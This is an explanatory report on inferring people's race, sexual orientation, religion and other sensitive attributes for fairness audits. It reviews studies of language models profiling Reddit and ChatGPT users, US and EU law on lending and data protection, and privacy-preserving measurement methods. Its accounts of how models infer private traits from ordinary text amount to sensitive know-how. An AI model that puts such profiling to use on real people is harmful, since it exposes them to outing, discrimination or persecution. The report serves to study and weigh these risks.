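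### What Likes, posts and chats reveal

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used data from about 58,000 volunteers to show how much a person's Facebook Likes could reveal. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 88% of the time. The equivalent figure was 95% for telling Black from white users and 82% for telling Christians from Muslims. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly about being gay, so the model relied mostly on apparently unrelated Likes.

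These percentages come from comparing pairs of people, one from each group, so they do not measure what share of the men the model would label gay are actually gay.

Language models can make similar inferences from ordinary writing, without a training set of Likes. *SPARC* (2026) credits Staab and colleagues with showing this in 2024 on 520 real Reddit profiles, hand-labelled with eight attributes. The models inferred the attributes from the text without relying on having memorised it.

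In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a network of the people, places and topics in each user's posts, then asked the model to infer attributes from the network and cite the posts behind each guess. They tested it on 208 real Reddit users with 93,591 comments, after filtering out direct statements of the answer. The model was right about sex for 88.5% of users and about age for 80.8%, counting a guessed age range as right if it contained the true age. A simpler method, which gave the model a user's whole history at once, did better when the history was short enough to fit.

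The model typically cited about 3% of a user's comments as evidence. From those comments alone, it recovered the attribute in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% from the same number of randomly chosen comments. In principle, a user could therefore hide a lot by deleting a few comments, but would need a tool like this one to find them.

The researchers knew the age or sex of all 208 users because each had stated it in a tag beside their username. People who keep such facts to themselves may write more carefully.

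#### Chat histories from four countries

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied people who had agreed to share their data for research. In February 2026 they collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and their answers to a demographic survey. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

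The researchers scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more members of a group and falls when it wrongly puts other people there. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the information about country and gender was present in the first 5% of a user's history. The paper is unclear about whether the researchers removed place names, so the country score may partly reflect them.

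The model's errors followed stereotypes, so it exposed people who fitted them and misdescribed people who did not. It tended to classify users who asked technical questions as men and users who wrote fluent English as American. It classified half of the women as men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024, so current models may infer more. But a confident answer does not prove that a model found real evidence. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), researchers asked models to look up social media accounts and describe their owners. The models gave answers even for suspended accounts, and were about as accurate on gender and political orientation as they were for active ones. They may have relied mainly on usernames and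 visual cues.

Inferring attributes from text can also make an audit circular when the audited model ranks posts, as Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*. If certain phrases lead the predictor to label an author as young and also lead the ranking model to reject the post, the audit will find a gap between "young" and "old" authors whatever their real ages.

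### Are population statistics private?

In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, ten researchers in differential privacy and cryptography argue that BISG does not violate privacy (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They compare it to medical research. Studies have established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. But the studies did not invade his privacy, and some took place before he was born. In the same way, they argue, a BISG prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the population. If someone moves across the country, the prediction may change, although the person's ethnicity does not.

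Differential privacy formally guarantees that a published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data, so taking part reveals little about that person. It does not prevent anyone from learning about that person from other people's data. One study found that BISG worked about as well with census data protected in this way as with older census data. Bun and colleagues, responding to that study, saw this as a success because the protected data had kept its statistical patterns.

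Their argument is convincing for the people whose answers went into the census tables. If learning a general pattern violated everyone's privacy, almost all research on people would do so. The argument is less convincing for a loan applicant when the lender applies those tables to them. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose private information about someone, even though differential privacy does not count this as a violation. An insurer that raises Mr. S's premium has affected him personally, wherever its statistics came from.

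#### Does a public surname make the guess harmless?

Suppose a lender has a customer named Garcia. Many Americans would guess from the surname that she is Hispanic, and she probably knows this. Under Rumbold and Wilson's test, she has little basis for claiming that the guess invades her privacy.

A Black customer with a typically white surname may not know that a lender can combine his surname with his address, which may reverse the guess that the surname alone suggests. The same test would give him a stronger claim than the other customer, although both gave the lender the same kind of information.

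Attaching the guess to an account matters even for Ms Garcia. A loan officer who notices her surname sees one file at a time. Stored probabilities let anyone with access list every customer who is probably Hispanic, and they remain after the officer has forgotten her. But someone who has the customers' names and addresses could recreate the probabilities from public tables in an afternoon, so storing them mostly adds convenience. Storing sexual orientation inferred from Likes would reveal more, because an outsider could not easily reproduce the inference.

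### Can drawing a conclusion violate a right?

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the more sweeping claim that drawing conclusions from legitimately obtained information never violates anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys have failed. Smith didn't know that dialysis implies this and would have preferred Tom not to know, yet Tom seems to have done nothing wrong. Mainz extends the claim to machine learning, arguing that a neighbour who learns what truck Jones drives may use public data to predict that Jones votes Republican.

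His two main reasons are that a series of legitimate steps should not produce an illegitimate result, and that merely having a thought does not seem to be the kind of act that can violate someone's rights.

Rumbold and Wilson would reply that Smith gave up his privacy only over what he knew he was revealing. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as obtaining information legitimately, which Mainz leaves open. He accepts that companies may have acquired much of their data illegitimately. He also suggests that his principle would not protect Tom if Tom had asked about the dialysis to trick Smith into revealing more. That exception might also apply to a lender that collects an address for a loan, intending from the start to use it to estimate race.

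Even if Mainz is right, his principle covers only inferring itself. He accepts that conduct resulting from a racist thought can violate rights even when the thought does not. Storing an inferred attribute, selling it or using it to set a price also goes beyond thinking, so his argument does not answer the objection about lasting records.

### Reporting only totals

An audit's result is a comparison of groups, so the auditor does not need to publish anything about individuals. Some of the practitioners whom Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed found inference more acceptable if nothing about individuals was published.

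Reporting only totals protects people less than it seems to. If an employer reports 12 gay employees in March and 13 in April, and one person joined in between, anyone who knows who joined can guess that the new employee is gay. To produce the totals, someone also usually has to calculate the probability that each person has the attribute, and may keep those probabilities. Technical safeguards can reduce both risks.

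Andrus and Villeneuve argue that such safeguards focus on whether others can identify a person in the data and neglect whether people have any say over what data exists. An anonymous total can still misrepresent a group. BISG's figure for Asian Americans, for example, can hide a disadvantage that affects only some communities within that category. People can also use group statistics to excuse unequal treatment. Andrus and Villeneuve cite insurers, who have used average differences in risk to justify charging some demographic groups more.

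### The cost of not measuring

The people whose privacy is at stake may also face discrimination that nobody has measured. Researchers had to infer taxpayers' race to discover that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The agency then changed how it selected returns. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Andrus and Villeneuve, most state and local records often left out patients' race. This obscured the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until data collection and inference improved.

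Keeping an attribute from a model does not make the model neutral, as Pagan and colleagues showed with 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 survey respondents. They gave three language models only the text of the posts and had them recommend 10 from each set of 100. The share of posts written by people aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the recommended posts than among the rejected ones, while the share written by Black people was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower. The models favoured long, negative and opinionated posts about news and social problems, which some groups write more often. Giving the models each author's demographics, on top of the text and engagement figures, made little further difference.

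This is a strong argument for measuring gaps, but it does not always justify inferring people's attributes. Pagan and colleagues could detect the gaps without guessing because the authors they studied had reported their own attributes in a survey. The tax researchers had no comparable source for the whole country.

Measurement also helps only if someone acts on it. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that a company which holds the data and chooses the fairness measure could make small adjustments and declare its system fair without improving anyone's experience. The group would then bear the privacy risk without benefiting. They point out that small studies and interviews can also reveal unequal treatment, with less surveillance.

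### Which attributes carry the most risk?

The danger depends on how secret an attribute usually is and what a hostile person or government could do with it.

| Attribute | Data that can suggest it | Possible results of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Surname, address | Discrimination in lending, hiring or advertising |
| Religion | Name in some countries, search history | From very little to persecution, depending on the country |
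| Health | Searches, posts, speech | Stigma, costlier insurance, loss of work |
| Sexual orientation | Friends, Likes | Outing, harassment, violence |
| Immigration status | Country of birth, language, contacts | Detention, deportation |

In the United States, race is usually the least secret of the five attributes, since neighbours and colleagues often perceive it. It also has the best-tested predictors and a long history of use in audits. Inferring it can still do harm, especially online, where other people may not have known someone's race.

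The risk from inferring religion varies more by place. In Lebanon, names can reliably identify members of some sects, but in many other countries they are a much weaker sign of religion. Behaviour can still reveal it there. For 212 Indian users who also shared their search and video histories, Zaman and Garimella found that search queries revealed religion and income particularly well. The same users had stated their caste, but the researchers refused to test whether a model could infer it, because a successful method might make caste profiling seem legitimate.

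Health information can come from sources that people do not think of as medical. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite research that inferred depression from Facebook and Twitter use, and Parkinson's disease from how people interact with a search engine. They also report that insurers had begun to use social media data to set premiums.

People often keep their sexual orientation secret, and there is no external test for it. Andrus and Villeneuve object to predicting it even when the prediction is accurate, because a predictor treats certain looks or habits as essential signs of being gay and doesn't allow for identities that change. An audit for bias against gay users would need some measure of orientation, but a person could lose their family or their safety because of a mistake or a leak.

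Immigration status is probably the most dangerous attribute to infer in the United States, because the government can act on it. A company's promise not to share the data offers little protection if the authorities can demand or buy it. Andrus and Villeneuve note that country of birth, language and contact lists can help reveal immigration status, so leaving it out of the file is not enough either.

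This order could be different in another country. An ethnic register that helps detect discrimination under one government could help the next one persecute people.

### What people accept, and whether asking works better

Evidence suggests that many people dislike such inferences, but little of it concerns fairness audits. Andrus and Villeneuve cite a survey in which most Facebook users were uncomfortable with the use of sensitive attributes to decide what they see. They also report that far fewer users of the gay dating app Grindr disclosed their HIV status there after learning that the company had shared this information with analytics firms.

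Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about search tools that had used language models to compile information about students. Many commenters felt violated and helpless. Their fear was realistic, since the researchers' own software could assemble a profile that was over 90% accurate from little more than a name and an employer or university, in under ten minutes and for less than $3. But people who comment on such a post are likely to be more worried than average, and they were reacting to strangers compiling profiles. They might feel differently about a bank that estimates race once, to check for discrimination, and then deletes the estimates.

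People can be surprisingly willing to share data when asked. The 1,057 participants in the ChatGPT study handed over their complete histories and answered questions about themselves. They knew and agreed to the purpose, and they were paid. They were also volunteers from an online work platform, so we can infer little from their willingness about people who would refuse.

Andrus and Villeneuve conclude that asking people directly probably gives the most accurate labels but also leaves the most gaps. People from heavily monitored groups have good reasons to distrust another request for data, so the gaps may be largest where the audit most needs answers. To improve trust, they recommend stating a specific, limited purpose, reporting back on how the data helped, and letting people correct or withdraw their answers. They also suggest that an independent trust or a cooperative could hold the data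 on people's behalf.

Low response rates can make a survey impractical. A lender needs about 2,100 answers from a group to measure a gap to within 3 percentage points. If the group makes up 10% of applicants and one applicant in ten answers, the lender must ask 210,000 people. If half answer, it must ask 42,000. A national bank could manage either number, but a small car-loan company might not have that many applicants.

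## What does the law allow?

Lenders in the United States can generally estimate applicants' race to look for discrimination, but they risk breaking the law if they use the estimate to decide who gets a loan. In the European Union, even estimating someone's ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation requires a specific legal justification. In July 2026, a new US credit rule removed one of the main reasons lenders had for measuring racial gaps, and an amendment to the EU's AI Act let more companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

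### The Ally settlement

The best-known American case that relied on inferred race is the 2013 action against Ally, one of the country's largest car lenders. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's credit, and the dealer could add a markup and keep part of the extra interest. The CFPB and the Department of Justice determined that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher rates because of this system between April 2011 and December 2013. Car lenders generally may not ask about race, so the agencies estimated it with BISG.

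Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages (an average of about $340 per borrower) and $18 million in penalties. According to the Department of Justice, it also had to refund discriminatory overcharges for the next three years unless it significantly reduced the disparities. Ally would have to keep estimating its customers' race to know whether the disparities had fallen enough.

The agencies alleged that letting dealers choose the markup had a disparate impact on minority borrowers, as Goodwin's *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013) explains. Under this legal theory, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. At the time, Regulation B allowed such a practice only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

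Inferred race was useful under this theory because the theory depends on group averages. The agencies did not have to prove that Ally or any dealer meant to charge minority borrowers more. The theory also gave lenders a reason to run their own tests. Suppose a lender had two scoring models that predicted defaults equally well, but the racial gap estimated with BISG was 12 points for one and 5 points for the other. The lender would have had trouble defending the model with the larger gap.

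Ally settled but did not accept the finding. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Ally to Pay $98M in Lending Discrimination Settlement*, the company said its own analysis had not shown "measurable discrimination by auto dealers". The Washington Times (2013) reported that lawmakers of both parties were already questioning the CFPB's guidance on car lending. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the BISG estimates were good enough. Critics later cited studies in which BISG overstated racial gaps.

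In 2014, the CFPB published its own assessment of BISG, comparing the method's estimates with the race recorded on mortgage applications. It found that BISG predicted applicants' race better than surname or address alone. This answered only part of the criticism, which was about the size of the gaps rather than the labelling of individuals. Car buyers may also differ from mortgage applicants.

Congress later cancelled the car-lending guidance by joint resolution but did not change Regulation B or the law behind it, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), so regulators and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims.

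### Measuring race and acting on it

ECOA limits how a lender can respond to a gap it finds. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute, whether the lender wants to harm a group or help it. Guessing the attribute is no defence, since a lender that approves people with Black-sounding names at a lower credit score is still acting on race.

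| What the lender does with inferred race | Legal position in the US |
|---|---|
| Measures the gap in past decisions | Long accepted as a compliance check |
| Compares models, then applies the chosen one to everybody | Less settled, because race influenced the choice of model but not the treatment of any individual |
| Sets a different approval cut-off for each inferred group | Probably disparate treatment |

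The two theories can conflict, as they did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. *Ricci* concerned employment, but a lender that changes its policy because of an uncertain BISG estimate could face a similar argument.

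ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Before July 2026, a bank could limit such a program to members of one racial group if it had a written plan showing the need. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains.

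Federal officials have begun investigating lenders for efforts to help minority borrowers. In November 2026 California's attorney general joined other states in opposing a federal investigation of Wells Fargo's programs to expand home ownership among households of colour, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

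Finally, measuring a gap creates a record that a plaintiff might obtain in a lawsuit. The lender can keep the results of some self-tests confidential if it corrects the problems they reveal, but this privilege covers only tests that produce information the lender could not get from its own files, such as applicants' answers when asked their race. A BISG audit probably does not qualify, because it uses names and addresses already in those files.

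### The 2026 credit rule

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22 and in force since July 21, removed disparate impact from the regulation. The new text states that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate-impact liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposed rule opposed this change or other parts of the rule, but the agency adopted the change as proposed.

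#### The argument from the text

The CFPB concludes, mainly from the statute's wording, that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other listed attributes. It lacks the phrase that the Supreme Court relied on heavily in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. That phrase forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court reasoned that it concerns the results of an action as well as the motive.

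The best reply is in that same 2015 decision. The Court held that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property loans and similar transactions, also allows disparate-impact claims. That section doesn't mention results, and it bans discrimination in much the same terms as ECOA.

The CFPB answers that the second section appears alongside an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, so Congress must have had disparate impact in mind. ECOA's exemptions are different. For example, one lets lenders use age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system. That would otherwise be disparate treatment, so the exemption does not imply that ECOA covers anything beyond disparate treatment.

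Opponents of the change also cite ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the clause may distinguish between degrees of intent. A simpler answer is that ECOA also requires lenders to explain refusals to applicants, and a lender can break that requirement by accident.

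#### History and the Constitution

The history supports the opponents' case more clearly. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and regulators followed that view for almost 50 years. The CFPB gives the report little weight because Congress voted on the statute, not the report.

Courts have said little about whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, but the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the point.

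The CFPB also worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That guarantee restricts governments, so the CFPB's concern is with a federal rule that might pressure private lenders into treating people differently by race. Opponents reply that the old test never required equal outcomes, and that lending differs from university admissions because approving one applicant doesn't necessarily mean refusing another.

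Several opponents warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The CFPB responded that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. It added that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, that is Congress's choice, but it did not explain how anyone would find a model that discriminates without its developers intending it.

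#### What the rule leaves open

The law still prohibits lenders from adopting a neutral criterion, such as a list of postcodes, as a proxy to disadvantage a racial group. Some industry commenters wanted the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. A gap measured with BISG could therefore still serve as evidence in a case about intent.

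Commenters also asked the agency to confirm that lenders may keep using proxy analysis, the industry's term for methods such as BISG, to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other anti-discrimination laws. The law firm Husch Blackwell writes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the agency "signals" that lenders can continue. But the rule's section on disparate impact neither gives that assurance nor prohibits the practice.

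The CFPB's new text does not cover car dealers that routinely pass their loans on to outside finance companies, because the Federal Reserve writes the ECOA rules for those dealers. It does cover the finance companies, as well as dealers that lend directly and keep the loans.

### The lawsuits against the rule

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. One company, BLDS, sells statistical analysis to lenders and others, and the other, SolasAI, develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority because ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims.

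The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell set deadlines for written arguments that run until January 12, 2027. A decision before then is therefore unlikely. The publication also predicts that the loser will appeal and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB about ECOA.

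The court could also dismiss the case for lack of standing, without deciding what ECOA means. The non-profit plaintiffs must show that the rule directly interferes with their core activities, and Mayer Brown (2026) notes that a court dismissed an earlier National Fair Housing Alliance case in 2018 because the group lacked standing. The two companies may establish standing more easily if they can show that lenders are buying less analysis and software because of the rule.

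The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Like the first suit, it challenges the parts of the rule on disparate impact, special purpose credit programs and statements that discourage people from applying.

### Why lenders may still infer race

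A mortgage lender has a strong reason to measure racial gaps because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims. It also has less need to infer race, since mortgage applications usually record it.

A car lender has weaker reasons to keep its proxy analysis, and they depend more on where it operates. The Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans. But Husch Blackwell lists California, New York and Massachusetts among the states whose laws allow claims based on effects. Private plaintiffs can also still argue that ECOA allows them. If a court overturns the rule or a later administration reverses it, lenders could have to defend decisions they are making now. Husch Blackwell advises lenders to keep their proxy analysis and monitoring in place.

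Pressure from federal regulators has largely disappeared. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending exams, according to Cooley. Federal regulators are now less likely to bring a case like the one against Ally over an estimated gap, or to question a lender that never measures its gaps.

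### States that pull the other way

Some states have moved in the opposite direction, most explicitly in insurance. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to test whether the outside data and algorithms they use discriminate unfairly by race and other attributes. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurers that specified BIFSG for estimating race. Under the draft, an insurer would have to investigate further if approval rates differed by a statistically significant 5 percentage points or more.

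A fixed threshold like this doesn't account for the distortion that inference adds. Suppose the true gap is 8 points and 80% of the people in each inferred group are labelled correctly, with mistakes unrelated to approval. The measured gap would be 4.8 points, and the insurer would pass. If the mistakes are related to approval, an insurer with a small true gap could fail.

New York's financial regulator took a less prescriptive approach in a 2024 circular letter to insurers. It expects them to check whether their algorithms and outside data have disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups. If they do, the insurer should establish whether there is a legitimate reason and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The regulator lets insurers choose among several statistical measures and accepts that they may have to infer group membership.

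New Jersey has adopted disparate-impact rules that apply to lenders, among others. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike them down, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. This argument is strongest when a lender would comply by setting separate cut-offs by race, and weaker when it would drop an unnecessary requirement for everybody, which can narrow a gap between groups without treating any applicant differently.

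California's legislature also passed a bill in 2026 that would let the state step up enforcement of anti-discrimination law in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, September 3, 2026). A national lender may therefore have to measure racial gaps for some states even if no federal agency asks it to.

### Inferred attributes under EU data protection law

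EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, so companies there have reason to measure gaps between groups. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the data they need to do this.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so a company that estimates customers' sex from their first names needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR but not an Article 9 exception.

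The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveals sensitive attributes indirectly. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of an organisation receiving public money to declare private interests. An ethics commission published these declarations online. A declaration could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce sexual orientation. The Court therefore ruled that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data.

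Later decisions bring the law closer to covering statistical predictors, which the ruling did not involve. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated customers' orders as health data even though a customer might have been buying medicine for someone else. An estimate that a customer is 70% likely to belong to an ethnic minority would probably count as sensitive data too.

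Taken literally, this reasoning could make every list of surnames special-category data, since many surnames are associated with an ethnicity. The limit is unclear. But a company that calculates a probable ethnicity and attaches it to a named customer has made the inference itself, and would find it hard to argue that Article 9 does not apply.

The exceptions suit surveys better than inference. Explicit consent works for people who agree to state their religion for an audit, but people who withheld their religion have not consented to having it inferred. Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, but a surname on a loan application is not a public statement about ethnicity. A third allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law, such as the AI Act, provides for it.

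### Article 4a of the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 gave providers of high-risk AI systems a narrow permission to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring. A provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, so a bank that bought a scoring model from someone else could not rely on this permission to test the model on its own customers.

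Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026, replaces that permission with a broader one that also covers deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and AI systems and models outside the high-risk class. The bank can now use this permission if it meets the conditions.

The first condition is necessity. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have relaxed the original test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked legislators to keep the stricter wording, and the Council and Parliament restored it in their negotiations. Both authorities supported a wider permission in principle, but outside the high-risk class they wanted to limit its use to cases where bias could do serious harm.

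The safeguards carry over from the original Act:

- The company must be unable to find and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must limit reuse of the data by technical means and protect it with strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).
- Only authorised people may have access, and the company must document that access.
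- It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

#### Does the permission cover a guess?

Article 4a permits "processing", which the GDPR defines as any operation on personal data. That is broad enough to include inferring an attribute as well as collecting it. It would also be odd if an inferred ethnicity counted as sensitive data under the prohibition in Article 9 but not under the exception to it.

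Ioanna Papageorgiou's *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics, separates two questions: whether the data used to infer an attribute is legally sensitive, and whether using it is necessary. The Court's rulings largely settle the first. The second is harder and depends on the company's circumstances.

Inferring every customer's ethnicity is probably not strictly necessary if a bank could get enough answers by asking a sample, so the case for inference is stronger when few customers would answer. A company would also struggle to show that it needed a predictor that cannot measure the gap reliably, since such a predictor does not help to detect bias. This is a serious obstacle to inferring ethnicity in Europe, where most countries publish nothing like the American surname tables.

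Building the predictor raises the same legal issue, because the known attributes it learns from are also special-category data. A company relying on Article 4a would have to justify using both the known and the inferred attributes.

The safeguards also restrict how an audit can work. Because they ban access by other parties, a company will find it hard to give the data to an independent auditor, although a contractor working on the company's instructions may be treated differently. Deleting the data protects customers from the permanent files that critics of inference fear, but a bank that later updates its model may have to infer the attribute again and justify doing so.

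Article 4a also applies only to bias in AI systems. In the Ally case, car dealers chose the markups themselves, so a European regulator or lender investigating a similar practice would need another legal ground for estimating borrowers' ethnicity.

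## Can group disparities be measured without exposing individuals?

An auditor can measure a gap between groups without keeping a readable list of each person's group. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta have each built a system to do this. These systems make it harder for an employee or an intruder to look up someone's race, but all three still involve guessing the race of people who never stated it, and outsiders can check little of the work.

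### Answers that are wrong on purpose

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, replaces some true answers at random, so nobody can be sure any one answer is true. Anyone who knows the error rate can still correct the totals.

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants state whether they belong to group *a* or group *b*. The lender's software keeps each answer with probability 0.75 and otherwise records the other group. The records place 40% of applicants in group *b*. If the true share is *s*, then

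0.75*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.40

and *s* is 30%. The same correction works for approval rates. These are the numbers to expect, ignoring chance variation:

| | In group *a* | In group *b* | Recorded as *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| Approved | 420 | 120 | 195 |

The true approval rates are 60% for group *a* and 40% for group *b*. Calculated directly from the records, the rates would be 57.5% and 48.8%, a gap of less than 9 points. The auditor can recover the true gap by applying the correction separately to the approved applicants. Of these 540 people, 195 (36.1%) are recorded as members of group *b*, which implies a true share of 22.2%, or 120 people. Dividing 120 by the 300 members of group *b* gives an approval rate of 40%, and the other 420 approvals give 60% for group *a*.

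The correction works because the software changes answers at a known rate, regardless of the lender's decision. BISG's mistakes occur at an unknown rate and are not independent of that decision. Because the software changes some answers, the auditor needs about 4.6 times as many to estimate group *b*'s share as precisely as with true answers.

Randomised response satisfies a strict form of differential privacy, which requires that no recorded answer be more than *e*^ε times as likely for one true answer as for another, where ε is the privacy parameter. Here the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy, but the protection is never complete. Of the 400 people recorded as *b*, 225 belong to that group, so a record of *b* raises the probability that a person belongs to *b* from 30% to 56%.

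Privacy also depends on who randomises the answers and how often. If an applicant's phone randomises the answer before sending it, the lender never learns the true answer. If the lender does the randomising, the noise protects applicants only from people who see the altered table. If the lender randomises the same answers separately for each of five audits, someone who sees all five tables can take each applicant's most frequent answer and be correct for about 90% of applicants.

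### Three weak predictors

Randomised response works only for people who give an answer. For those who don't, *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposes guessing the missing attribute with three deliberately inaccurate predictors. Their frequent mistakes are meant to protect individuals, while the auditor corrects the totals.

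The auditor must learn how often the predictors are wrong without knowing anyone's true group. The evidence comes from how often the predictors agree. In the simplest case, there are two groups, each predictor has the same accuracy *q* for both, and the mistakes are independent. Two predictors then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If the two predictors agree on 57.2% of people, *q* is 69%. The equation also allows 31%, which the auditor can rule out by assuming that the predictors do better than guessing. Usually the error rates differ between groups and the group sizes are also unknown, so the auditor needs a third predictor to have enough equations.

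The correction for approval rates is

*H* = (*T*ᵀ*P*)⁻¹ *P̃H̃*

- *H̃* lists the measured approval rates of the inferred groups, and *H* lists the true rates.
- *P̃* and *P* are diagonal matrices with the inferred and true groups' shares of the population.
- *T* gives the probability that an approved member of each true group receives each label.

The product *P̃H̃* is the share of all people who were both approved and given each label, such as the 19.5% in the lending example. The inverse matrix converts these shares into shares for the true groups. With two groups and known error rates of 25%, this is the same calculation as before. Because *T* describes only approved people, the formula still works when labeling mistakes are related to the decision.

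To estimate *T* from agreement, each predictor must be informative, which for two groups means that its two error rates add up to less than 100%. The three predictors must also have the same error rates and make independent mistakes among people of the same true group.

Independence is hard to achieve, because three predictors that all rely on surnames will tend to mislabel the same people. Suppose three predictors are each 69% accurate but agree on 80% of people because they share mistakes. The simple equation above would estimate their accuracy at 89%, and the auditor would correct far too little for their errors.

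Zhu and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, using three name-based classifiers that averaged 68.85% accuracy in distinguishing Black defendants from others. The true gaps in positive predictions were around 20 points. The table shows the error in the measured gap, as a percentage of the true gap, across seven models.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Inferred labels, no correction | 41% to 51% |
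| Weighted estimator | 58% to 67% |
| Correction, separate error rates for each decision | 15% to 45% |
| Correction, one set of error rates for everyone | 11% to 31% |

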